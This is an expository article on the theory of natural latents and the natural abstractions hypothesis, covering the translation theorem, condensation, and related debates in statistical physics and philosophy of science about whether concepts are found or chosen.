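To derive it, we split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that seeing X₁ would remove, I(Λ′;X₁|Λ), and the part that would remain. The remaining part is at most H(Λ′|X₁). The removed part is at most the information that X₁ carries about X₂ and Λ′ together, given Λ. That information is I(X₁;X₂|Λ) plus whatever X₁ adds about Λ′ once X₂ is also known, which is at most H(Λ′|X₂). Small errors in the conditions therefore produce only a small error in the conclusion, which matters because exact natural latents are rare outside mathematics.

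In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Let Λ′ be the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Unless the coin is almost fair, the second batch nearly always has the same median, so seeing it leaves an average of only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Allowing that much error for each batch, the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so keeping the two errors separate halves the limit to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is roughly 0.04 bits.

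The median is not a natural latent, though, because it's a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and knowing which face came up more often in the first still leaves about 3 of them unexplained. Carol could instead record which of 16 equal bands the first batch's share of heads falls into. This reduces the mediation error to about 0.6 bits but raises the redundancy error to about 0.7, because more coins lie close to a boundary between bands. With longer batches, she could use finer bands for about the same error, so the latent would carry more information.

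### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

One direction follows from the previous theorem. Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, so Bob's latent determines hers. Alice can conclude this without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks.

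In the other direction, suppose Alice has the guarantee. It must hold for every mediating latent Bob might use, including X₁ itself, since a complete copy of X₁ always mediates. Her latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. A latent that is a function of each part is redundant by definition, and Alice's latent mediates by assumption, so it is natural. This argument also explains the problem with the lights. Alice's switch is a copy of the left light and Bob's is a copy of the right one, so both mediate, but neither determines the other.

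The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Alice thinks of a gas in terms of its temperature and Bob tracks every molecule in one half of the box, she can calculate the temperature from his latent, but he can't work out the state of each molecule from hers. When both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two concepts contain the same information. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* explains both properties using the bias of a die rolled 2,000 times. The bias is the smallest summary of everything in the first thousand rolls that is relevant to the second thousand, and the largest piece of information that someone could calculate from either thousand alone.

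The theorem's guarantee covers every possible Bob, including one who uses the whole of X₁ as a concept, even though no sensible person would memorise half the world to predict the other half. If Alice knew that Bob had a small memory or preferred simple explanations, she might be able to rely on a latent that wasn't natural.

### Which systems have a natural latent

A quantity is an exact natural latent of two parts of a system if it can be calculated with certainty from either part, and the parts are independent once its value is known. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to give Alice and Bob two ordinary dice or two dice numbered 7 to 12, and each of them rolls one. Either person can tell from their own roll which kind of dice they were given, because only ordinary dice can land on 6 or less. Once the kind is known, one roll gives no information about the other, so the kind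 of dice is an exact natural latent.

We can picture this as a table with a row for each possible X₁, a column for each possible X₂, and a probability in each cell. An exact natural latent divides the table into separate blocks. The table for the dice has two blocks, and every cell outside them has probability zero. All four combinations of the lights can occur, so their table is a single block. The only exactly redundant latent for the lights is therefore a constant, which doesn't mediate between them.

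Natural latents in real systems are approximate. The deterministic constraints of the Telephone Theorem, such as the energy of an isolated gas, are examples because they can be determined from the system's state at either of two times. If a system conserves one component of its state over some period and thoroughly scrambles the rest, its earlier and later states should be nearly independent given the conserved component. That component is then an approximate natural latent between the two times.

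Whether a latent counts as natural also depends on how someone chooses to divide the observations into parts. If we treat 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate parts, strict redundancy fails badly, because a single roll reveals almost nothing about the die's bias. A weaker form of redundancy holds, because any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate, but the proven bound on the error still grows with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500, so that each batch gives a decent estimate and the bound becomes much tighter.

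### What Alice and Bob must already share

The theorem has three premises, and translation can fail when any of them does.

The agents have to make the same predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, Wentworth and Lorell consider what happens if their predictions agree only approximately. For example, Alice and Bob might be modeling a system with a million bits of entropy. Alice is sure of a theory P, while Bob gives P a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and puts the rest of his belief in another theory, R. Bob would need 50 bits of evidence to reach even odds, about as much as correctly calling fifty coin flips. That is a small disagreement for a million-bit system. But until Bob gets that evidence, his natural latents are essentially those of R, which might have nothing in common with Alice's. Agents who learned from differently skewed samples of the world could disagree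 in this way.

This seems to be how concepts ought to behave. If a single experiment showed that one theory of the brain was right and another wrong, neuroscientists would revise their concepts, even though the result might take only a sentence to state. But it means that translation depends on the agents having first settled the large theoretical questions about a system.

*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) offers a partial remedy for agents who are unsure which theory is right. It considers a weighted average of several predictive models. If a latent is natural for the average, and remains so when the weights change, then it is natural for each model separately. The post's example is an investor who averages several models of share prices. "Market conditions" might be a natural latent for the average, because it can be estimated from half of the shares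 in an index and accounts for how prices move together. If that stays true as the weights shift, all of the models take market conditions into account. If one of the models produced random prices, market conditions would stop being natural for the average once that model received enough weight.

Alice and Bob also need to divide the world into the same parts. Otherwise they can have the same data and make the same predictions but end up with entirely different concepts. Suppose a clinic keeps a table with a row for each patient and a column for each test. Each result depends partly on how ill the patient is and partly on how the machine for that test is calibrated. If Alice treats each row as one part, her natural latent is the calibration of the machines, because the rows have that in common. If Bob treats each column as one part, his is the health of the individual patients, which the columns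 have in common.

The premise requires Alice and Bob to agree on only two parts of the world, and they can disagree about everything else. But the theory doesn't explain how they come to agree on those two. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) points out that both natural latents and Eisenstat's theory of condensation start with a few variables that the agents already share and derive further shared concepts from them. Wentworth proposes that locality in space picks out the right variables. If that works, it would explain the initial agreement for physical objects, but not for the variables in the clinic's table.

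The remaining premise is that both latents explain all the dependence between the parts. Suppose Bob predicts the two dice by memorising how often each pair of numbers comes up, with no idea that there are two kinds of dice. His predictions are perfect, but he has nothing that corresponds to Alice's concept. His latent is effectively a constant, and it leaves 1 bit of dependence unexplained. Given Bob's latent, Alice's is uncertain by exactly 1 bit, which is the most the theorem allows.

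If Bob's memory were limited, he could hardly avoid having the concept. Suppose he looks at X₁, condenses it into some internal state S, and then predicts X₂ from S alone. If his predictions are as good as they would be with X₁ still in front of him, then S contains everything in X₁ that helps predict X₂, so S mediates between them. The theorem then applies to S, so Alice's natural latent must be a function of S. The same is true of any system that predicts optimally through an internal bottleneck, whatever its design.

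That function could still be impossible to use in practice. Like the earlier theorems, this one counts information even if no real observer could extract it, as with a cryptographic digest. Someone who wants to find human concepts inside a neural network therefore needs a practical way to extract the information as well as a proof that it is present.

### From the theorem to the hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell have proved that if a natural latent exists over two parts of the world, and the premises hold, then translation is possible in principle. The natural abstractions hypothesis also requires that such latents are common in the world and that many kinds of mind use them.

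Wentworth's earlier arguments from limited capacity and robustness suggest that minds will use natural latents where they exist. Limited capacity favours the smallest sufficient summary, and robustness favours information that a system could recover from several places. A natural latent is both the smallest such summary and the largest body of such information. But the theorem about bottlenecks shows only that an optimal predictor's internal state determines the natural latent. The state may also contain other information, and the latent may not appear there as a separate component.

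As evidence that convergence happens in practice, they note that babies learn words from a few examples, that networks have features people can interpret, and that engineers can often merge separately trained networks. These observations are consistent with natural latents but don't test for them. To test directly, researchers would pick two parts of a real system, check whether a candidate concept satisfies mediation and redundancy, and then look for that concept in the minds or machines that predict the system.

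The conditional result could still help scientists test whether a concept is likely to survive a future scientific revolution, without knowing what the new theory will be. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, correctly predicts how most planets move, and any replacement had to reproduce those predictions. If a physicist's concepts were natural latents over the phenomena the old theory got right, a new theory that fully explained the connections between those phenomena would have to contain those concepts in some form. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that speakers can similarly look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach words to those, although they still have to work out which words go with which latents.

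Other assumptions can also make latents unique. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) studies systems in which many low-level variables, such as genes or neurons, influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. It shows that the factors can be recovered, up to simple relabelling, if each has "anchors", which are low-level variables that influence only that factor and others that only that factor influences. The paper's summaries of a system must also predict the effects of interventions, such as activating a group of neurons, which the theory of natural latents doesn't require. Anchors play a similar role to redundancy, since both conditions require that a hidden quantity can be clearly observed in some parts of the world. Neither result establishes how common such parts are.

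### Noisy latents and a withdrawn proof

So far, redundancy has required each part to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser condition, in which either part adds little information about the latent once the other is known, so I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) are both small. They call a latent that meets the looser condition stochastic, and one that meets the strict condition deterministic.

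A reader of their work suggested the example of a bathroom's temperature, which affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose that once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror, and that once you've seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin. Temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, even though neither observation reveals the exact temperature. Either observation does reveal a coarser latent, which is whether the temperature is above or below the point at which the mirror changes. This works only if the mirror and your skin change at about the same temperature.

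Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a coarser, deterministic one does too, with errors of comparable size. This is easy to prove in the exact case, where the coarse latent is the label of the block in the table of probabilities, but the approximate case was much harder. In April 2025 they offered a cash prize for a proof, and in August they published one themselves, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". In a forum introduction to *Natural Latents* the following month, they said the result let them drop stochastic latents, which had given an earlier paper weaker guarantees and "this ugly and confusing caveat on everything".

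The proof later turned out to contain an invalid step that they couldn't repair. The translation theorem was unaffected because it uses the deterministic definition throughout and has its own proof. But they could no longer be sure that this stricter definition covers every case the looser one does. They published a new proof, *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural Latent*, on 11 August 2026.

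A comment on the new proof explains why the theorem fails if the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. In the two-lights example, suppose a stochastic latent shows the left light's position 1% of the time, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, slightly below the 0.531 bits of a constant latent, and its redundancy error under the looser definition is only 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent has to sort the four possible outcomes into fixed groups, so it can't reveal something only occasionally. A constant latent is ruled out because it mediates slightly worse, and any other grouping has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times the stochastic latent's. If the stochastic latent showed the position only 0.1% of the time, the ratio would be about a thousand. The theorem avoids this problem if it allows a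 little slack in mediation or bounds the sum of the errors.

The result is useful in practice because stochastic latents are easier to look for. According to Wentworth and Lorell, a researcher can search a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. If the new proof is correct, any such triple implies that there is a deterministic latent nearby, and the translation theorem applies to that latent.

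### Condensation

A natural latent represents everything the parts share as one undivided whole, but human concepts seem to come in layers, with "oak" below "tree" and "tree" below "plant". Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers whole systems of latents and the conditions under which two such systems must match.

In *Condensation*, a review of the theory, Abram Demski (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are spread over a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the only aim is to minimise the total amount of text fetched. Facts that bear on several questions should go into a shared notebook with several tags. Otherwise, a visitor who asks about both fluid mechanics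 and population dynamics makes the clerk carry two copies of the same chapter on differential equations. Ordinary data compression minimises the size of the whole library and may produce an unreadable mess, whereas condensation favours keeping unrelated facts in separate notebooks.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen independently, from "cat" and "dog" for animals or "hammer" and "saw" for tools. The data contain 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table compares three ways of filing the data by how many bits a clerk would have to read.

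| Question | Bits needed | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The "bits needed" column gives the joint entropy of the answers, and no filing system can use fewer bits. A condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every possible question. Filing the topic under all three words does this, while the other systems store the topic more than once and so use more bits than necessary for some questions. In this theory, a concept is therefore a piece of information together with the set of things it is about.

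Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, set out when a perfect condensation is possible. Each observation must by itself determine every latent filed under both it and at least one other observation, as "dog" determines the topic. The latents must also be independent of one another, except for dependence that passes through more widely filed latents. These conditions closely resemble redundancy and mediation, and Gillen and Chiang prove several links between the two theories. Any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error if the latent is filed under every observation and the observations themselves are filed separately. Conversely, for any group of observations in a good condensation, the collection of all latents that contribute to more than one of them mediates between the observations and can be recovered after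 losing any one of them. If the group has no finer structure, the collection can be recovered from a single observation, as a full natural latent must be.

Eisenstat's main theorem is that if two people both have perfect condensations of the same variables, each latent in one is a function of the matching latent in the other together with all the latents filed more widely. Agreement between two natural latents is the special case with only one shared latent. A condensation also includes private details, such as the result of one coin flip, which a natural latent leaves out because nothing else reveals them.

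Demski lists several limits of the theory. Some data have no good condensation, even approximately. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a light shows whether the coins match. The three facts together contain only 2 bits, because any two determine the third. But any two are independent, so no pair has shared information to put in a shared notebook, and no filing system reaches the minimum for every question. The theory, like the translation theorem, also ignores how much computation is needed. Its results also depend on the rule that a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, which is hard to justify as a description of thought.

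According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach is too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent things. Eisenstat would rather explain how agents come to share concepts without assuming a correct set. The mathematics doesn't yet reflect this difference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, has since relaxed the theory. "Almost perfect" condensation requires only that a reasonable number of the relevant observations together reveal each latent, whereas the earlier version required a single observation to do so. For example, if each observation is the sum of two rolls from a collection of biased dice, many sums together reveal a bias, though no single sum does. Under these conditions, two good systems of latents match one to one if the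 latents are well separated, meaning that no two of them are about nearly the same set of observations. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that a system whose cost of fetching notebooks is close to the minimum satisfies the relaxed conditions on recovery and independence, and that the converse holds if the recovery condition is strengthened.

One-to-one matching fails for things that have structure at every scale. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, in which someone steps left or right at random a thousand times. One can summarise the walk by its position near the middle, then by positions near the middle of each half, and so on. Alice might first split the walk at step 500 and Bob at step 480. Bob's position at step 480 has no exact counterpart among the first few positions Alice records, but a handful of hers together nearly determine it, and vice versa. Eisenstat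 expects similar behaviour in magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, where regions of aligned atoms contain smaller regions of the opposite alignment, and so on. He asks whether matching each concept to a few others is the best that can be proved for such systems. If it is, two minds could understand a coastline or a tree's branches equally well without their concepts matching one to one.

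Experiments on condensation have barely begun. Kirchner scored several methods of extracting features from small language models, treating each feature as a candidate concept. One was the sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity using features, only a few of which are active at once. On artificial data with seven hidden concepts, it got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also beat principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, on the opening words of children's stories. But principal component analysis did better on a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had just been repeated, because a few coarse yes-or-no features describe a choice among 50 better than a few features that each detect one word. These scores measure how well a method suits the data. Kirchner has not tested Eisenstat's theorem itself,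 which would require training two such systems separately and checking whether they arrive at the same concepts when both score well.

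## Whether macroscopic variables are found or chosen

Wentworth thinks the variables people use to describe a gas come from the gas itself. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research update, he argues that energy, volume and the number of molecules summarise a gas equally well for a human, an alien and a superintelligence, however their minds work. In his words, "it is a property of the physical gas" that, once collisions have wiped out the other details, these few numbers contain everything useful for predicting it. He calls this approach "territory-first". The "mind-first" alternative is to train several neural networks on real-world data and look for what they have in common. *What is Abstraction?*, a post written before he stated the hypothesis, already described natural abstractions as "a property of the territory".

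The claim is about which information lasts, and Wentworth lists several things it leaves open. Scientists may be able to use natural latents to identify which variables should appear in a law, but not to work out what the law is or how to write it down. For example, he wants to know why nearly every technical diagram consists of boxes joined by lines. A commenter on *The Plan* suggested that people can't keep track of many interacting causes, so they draw diagrams only where a simple one will do. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98 °C and not at −96 °C, although a simulation of the molecules gives the answer. If the commenter is right, human limits affect the format of scientific descriptions even where they don't affect which quantities appear in them.

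Studying the world also risks circularity, because people have to use some of their own concepts to do it. A commenter on an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell thought that thermodynamics comes closer than most subjects to avoiding this. Thermodynamics began with the observation that heat moves things and arrived at entropy and macrostates much later, whereas a theory that begins with "dogs are things" has assumed the concept it is meant to explain.

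### Convergent realism

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar view, convergent realism, which Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd defended in the 1970s and 1980s. It holds that the world has a definite, mind-independent structure, that successful scientific theories describe this structure approximately, and that later theories describe it better. The main argument for it is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Wentworth's hypothesis is weaker in one respect, because two observers can share a natural latent without either having a true theory, but stronger in another, because it covers every sufficiently capable mind and not only scientists who have read each other's work.

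Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) made the best-known case against the view by listing successful theories whose central terms turned out to refer to nothing. One was the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, which bodies exchange but never create or destroy. It correctly predicts that a kilogram of water at 80 °C mixed with a kilogram at 20 °C will end up at 50 °C. It fails for friction, which produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues.

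Natural latents give a fairly good account of which part of the caloric theory survived. In mixing experiments, the total amount of heat is conserved, and an experimenter can work it out from measurements taken either before or after mixing. Physicists still use that quantity, as energy, but no longer think heat is a fluid. A chemist in 1790 could only have known which part of the concept would last by noticing which experiments each part explained.

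Realists also need an account of how an old theory relates to its successor. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel proposed that one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's, together with "bridge laws" that connect their vocabularies. Even simple cases don't quite fit. Galileo's law says that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory gravity weakens by about 0.03% for each kilometre of height, so Newton's theory implies only that Galileo's law is approximately true. Paul Feyerabend objected that words also change meaning from one theory to the next. In Newton's physics, the mass of a box of gas is the sum of the masses of its parts, while in relativity, heating the gas increases its total mass.

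Wentworth and Lorell ask when concepts are guaranteed to carry over to a new theory, using the reduction of general relativity to Newtonian gravity as their example. In their answer, natural latents play the role of Nagel's bridge laws. But the translation theorem assumes that both theories make the same predictions, so applying it to Galileo and Newton would require considering only measurements too coarse to tell their theories apart. For a stone dropped 50 metres in a vacuum, the predicted fall times differ by about 20 millionths of a second, which is too little for a stopwatch to detect.

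### Entropy and the choice of variables

Critics of the territory-first view argue that even the gas, its best case, depends on choices and assumptions from outside it. They point out that there are many ways to group microstates, that the growth of entropy requires an assumption about the early universe, that temperature has different physical bases in different systems, and that the theories of physics don't fit together smoothly. Some also object that people choose what goes into a dataset, which is a separate problem from the physics.

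The argument about grouping usually starts with entropy. In statistical physics, the entropy of a macrostate measures how many microstates belong to it. Boltzmann's formula is S = k log W, where W is that number, log is the natural logarithm and k is a constant. Suppose 10²³ molecules start in one half of a box and then spread through all of it. Each molecule has twice as many places to be, so W grows by a factor of 2 to the power 10²³, and S rises by about 0.96 joules per kelvin.

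Positions and velocities vary continuously, so counting microstates requires dividing them into small cells, whose size classical physics doesn't fix. This division is one kind of coarse-graining, a choice of how to group microstates. The size of the cells matters less than critics suggest. Doubling the number of cells available to each molecule by making them smaller multiplies W by the same factor before and after the gas spreads, so the entropy still rises by 0.96. Jaynes (1965) noted in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* that such changes only add a constant to the entropy as long as the number of particles stays the same.

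Choosing which properties define the macrostates matters more. The mathematician Harold Grad (1961) held that there are many entropies, and that the right one depends on a person's interests, the phenomena under study, the available precision and the method of description. He blamed much of the confusion in the subject on the belief, "possibly theological in origin", that there is only one.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes treated statistical mechanics as reasoning from incomplete information. The Gibbs entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread over the microstates, and the laws of mechanics keep it exactly constant in an isolated system. Many textbooks make it grow by dividing the microstates into cells and averaging the distribution within each cell. Jaynes considered this artificial, because the averaged and original distributions give the same predictions for everything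 the experimenter measures.

Jaynes showed that the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease, follows without any blurring. The entropy that an experimenter measures in a settled gas equals the largest Gibbs entropy compatible with the measured energy. Suppose the experimenter moves a piston, lets no heat in or out, and waits for the gas to settle again. The Gibbs entropy stays the same, and the new measured entropy is the largest value compatible with the new energy, so it can't be smaller than the old one. This proof depends on which quantities the experimenter measures and controls, but not on the size of any cells. He described W as a measure of both the experimenter's ignorance of the microstate and their lack of control over it.

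Some physicists reject this emphasis on the experimenter. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) argues that Boltzmann's entropy matches thermodynamics better than Gibbs's when a system is not in equilibrium, and that it is a property of an individual system rather than of a probability distribution. On this view, a gas has an entropy regardless of what anyone knows about it. But somebody still has to say which microstates count as the same macrostate.

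*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) gives an example in which the choice of macroscopic variables has practical consequences. Two different gases at the same temperature and pressure sit on either side of a partition. When the partition is removed, the gases mix, and for half a mole of each the entropy rises by about 5.8 joules per kelvin, however similar the two gases are. If both sides contain the same gas, the entropy doesn't change. Jaynes then imagines that argon comes in two kinds that nobody can yet tell apart, because they differ only in that one dissolves in whifnium, an undiscovered element. Today's chemists would mix two samples of argon and record no change in entropy, and all their measurements would be correct.

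After the discovery of whifnium, a chemist could make a piston that lets one kind of argon through and holds back the other. If the two kinds started on opposite sides, the mixing gases would push the piston. At 27 °C they could do up to about 1,700 joules of work, enough to lift a 70 kg person two and a half metres. This chemist therefore has to include the 5.8 joules per kelvin of mixing entropy. According to Jaynes, the two chemists can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong. If the second secretly used the piston on the first one's gas, the first might think that the second law had failed. The discovery of isotopes nearly created this situation and left textbook writers unsure whether to include the entropy of mixing them.

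This is less of a problem for the hypothesis than it first appears. Wentworth's list for the gas includes energy, volume and the number of molecules, but not entropy. Jaynes regarded energy and mass as physically real properties of the microstate and denied only that entropy was one. The two chemists agree about everything on Wentworth's list. They also measure the same temperature and pressure, because the extra entropy depends on the proportions of the two kinds of argon, not on energy or volume.

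The second chemist does have one more variable, the share of each kind on each side. With the partition in place, the gas preserves those shares whether or not anyone can detect them. The first chemist's list is therefore shorter, but it doesn't conflict with the second's. Which quantities last is a property of the physical gas, although an observer can use only those their instruments can detect. Jaynes would roughly agree. He thought experimenters were free to choose their variables, but that a choice was useful only if the variables had reproducible connections with one another, such as the gas law.

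### A chain of four states

Having many possible groupings would be a serious problem for the hypothesis only if they were all about equally good, and a small example suggests they need not be. Suppose a system has four states and moves at random at each time step. From state 1 or 2, it moves to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. From state 3 or 4, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45. In the long run it spends a quarter of its time in each state.

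An observer who doesn't know the current state has 2 bits of uncertainty about the next one. Knowing the current state reduces this to 1.47 bits, so it provides 0.53 bits of information about the next state. There are 15 ways to sort four states into groups. The table shows how much of this information remains if the observer knows only the current group.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Bits about the next state |
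|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 4 | 0.53 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 3 | 0.53 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 2 | 0.53 |
| {1, 3}, {2}, {4} | 3 | 0.27 |
| {1}, {2, 3, 4} | 2 | 0.17 |
| {1, 3}, {2, 4} | 2 | 0 |

Grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 loses no information about the next state, because both states in each group lead to the same probabilities. Grouping 1 with 3 loses all of it, because an observer who knows only that the state is 1 or 3 must average two opposite forecasts and give each next state a probability of 0.25. Someone could still group the states into odd and even numbers, but they could not predict whether the next state will be odd any better than a coin toss, even if they knew the current state exactly.

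Of the 15 groupings, four keep all 0.53 bits, and only one of those has as few as two groups. *Brainchildren*, a Bactra Review piece on a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, cites proofs by James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi of the general result behind this example. Grouping together all the pasts that lead to the same forecast gives a process's "causal states". These are the smallest summary that keeps all the predictive information, and they are unique apart from events of probability zero. So even two observers with different minds will choose the same grouping if they both want the smallest complete summary of the same process.

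The best grouping is not necessarily a natural latent. The current group, {1, 2} or {3, 4}, perfectly mediates between the current state and the next, but the next state leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which group the system was in before. If the chance of switching groups were 0.1% instead of 10%, this uncertainty would fall to about 0.01 bits. We can therefore use the dynamics to rank the groupings even where the translation theorem guarantees little, and the guarantee becomes stronger as switching becomes rarer.

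Unlike a classical gas, the chain also has built-in randomness. If a system cycled through states 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a fixed order, every grouping would lose information. The same is true of a gas for an observer who knows every position and velocity exactly. The gas's apparent randomness comes from the limits of measurement, so the ranking of its groupings depends partly on the observer's precision.

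For a gas, though, the dependence is weak, because uncertainty roughly doubles at each collision. Measurements a million times more precise let an observer follow a molecule for only about 20 more collisions, which take a few billionths of a second in ordinary air. In the forum exchange *The conversation*, Wentworth also argues that pressure stays natural even for someone who cares about a single particle. The dependence would be stronger in a system that amplified small errors more slowly.

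### The early universe, temperature and scale

The laws of mechanics work equally well backwards in time. For every microstate a gas reaches by spreading out from one half of a box, there is another, with all the velocities reversed, from which it gathers back into that half. Henri Poincaré also proved that an isolated gas will eventually return very close to its starting state, although for 10²³ molecules this would take far longer than the age of the universe. Mechanics alone therefore doesn't explain why people see gases spread out but never gather.

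Many physicists hold that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy. David Albert's *Time and Chance* (2000) calls this assumption the Past Hypothesis. John Earman objected in 2006 that the assumption may be "not even false", because the entropy of the early universe may not be well defined.

This dispute matters to anyone who wants to explain the gas from its molecules alone. When Wentworth says that chaos wipes out detail, he assumes that the microstate is not one of the rare ones arranged to do something improbable, and the Past Hypothesis is one attempt to justify that assumption. But the dispute has little bearing on whether observers share concepts. Humans, aliens and computers all have the same early universe in their past, so an assumption about it can't lead them to different variables. The Natural Abstractions Hypothesis is only that natural abstractions depend on the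 world's structure, which includes its history.

Critics also point out that no single microscopic property corresponds to temperature in every system. In the air of a hot oven, temperature reflects the average kinetic energy of the molecules. But the oven walls are solid, with atoms that vibrate in place, and the radiation between the walls consists of massless photons whose number is not conserved.

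This does not seem to count against the hypothesis. The air, the walls and the radiation settle at the same temperature, so measuring any one of them gives the temperature of the others, as redundancy requires. The definition of a natural latent does not depend on what the parts are made of. A concept that applies to molecules, crystals and light is more likely to be useful to an unfamiliar kind of mind than one that applies only to molecules.

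A related complaint is that the standard counting argument for the behaviour of a gas assumes that its molecules don't affect one another, which is untrue of liquids and solids. This limits only that derivation, since Jaynes showed in his 1965 paper that the Gibbs entropy accounts for the forces between particles and is equally valid for gases, liquids and solids.

An observer chooses the timescale of a forecast, and the physical system determines how many temperatures are needed at that timescale. In 1951, Edward Purcell and Robert Pound suddenly reversed the magnetic field around a crystal of lithium fluoride. For several minutes, the spins of the atomic nuclei, which act like tiny magnets, had a different temperature from the rest of the crystal. A forecast over a few seconds would need both temperatures, but by the next day one would be enough.

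The argument about scale is more damaging. In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), Robert Batterman argued that the theories of physics often fail to turn smoothly into one another. Sunlight reflecting inside a coffee cup forms a bright curve, called a caustic, on the coffee's surface. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness along the curve, while wave theory predicts a finite peak with fine fringes beside it. As the wavelength shrinks towards zero, wave theory should approach ray theory, but at the simplest kind of caustic the peak grows by about 26% each time the wavelength halves, without limit. To describe the fringes, physicists use ideas from both theories.

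This is a difficulty for the theory of natural latents because its translation theorem requires two observers who make the same predictions. Someone who thinks in rays and someone who thinks in waves agree closely about the brightness except at the caustic, where the theorem therefore gives no guarantee. This limits Wentworth and Lorell's hope of identifying concepts that will survive a scientific revolution, because new theories tend to matter most where the old ones break down. The disagreement also counts against the idea that a single set of variables describes the world at every scale.

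Even if physics is a patchwork, a person and an AI may still find the same patches, and the same variables at a given scale. Batterman's other main subject, the behaviour of materials near critical points, supports the hypothesis. Close to its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, a fluid behaves in some ways exactly like a magnet about to lose its magnetism. The difference in density between the liquid and the vapour vanishes as roughly the 0.33 power of the distance from the critical temperature, and so does the magnetisation of certain magnets. Nearly every microscopic detail is irrelevant to this behaviour. Physicists explain this by repeatedly averaging over small regions, and they have to choose how to average. Some choices are worse than others, as with the groupings of the four states, and a bad one may give no answer, but the choices that work give the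 same power.

### Natural kinds, natural properties and real patterns

Philosophers have long asked why some ways of classifying things are better than others. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine noted that people expect similar things to behave similarly, and asked why their sense of similarity should fit the world. He answered that natural selection had shaped it, because animals that generalised badly tended to die before they could breed. This would explain the inductive bias that lets a baby learn "apple" from one or two examples.

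But Quine thought this inherited sense of similarity was only a starting point. He expected a mature science to replace everyday similarity with its own classifications. Colour, for example, matters a great deal to human perception but very little to fundamental physics. He would probably grant that human concepts fit the world well enough for our ancestors' purposes. That claim is weaker than human-compatibility, which says that people's everyday concepts summarise the world best.

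Boyd's account is closer to Wentworth's. In the 1980s and 1990s, he described many natural kinds as clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Members of a species, for example, share a body plan, a diet and a way of reproducing because they inherit similar genes and face similar conditions. No single property is essential, and some cases, like the whale, can fall at the edge of two clusters. Such a cluster is likely to be redundant, because anyone who observes a few of the properties can infer many of the others. Boyd would therefore grant that trees and species are real kinds. He added that a kind is natural relative to the purpose it serves in a science, so ecologists and geneticists may divide the same organisms differently without either being wrong.

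David Lewis defended an objective ranking of properties by naturalness in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that any collection of things, however arbitrary, corresponds to a property, but that only a small number of properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural. Others are natural to a degree that depends on how simply they can be defined from the perfectly natural ones. Lewis used this ranking to explain how words get definite meanings. If two properties fit a speaker's usage of a word equally well, the more natural one is the better candidate for its meaning.

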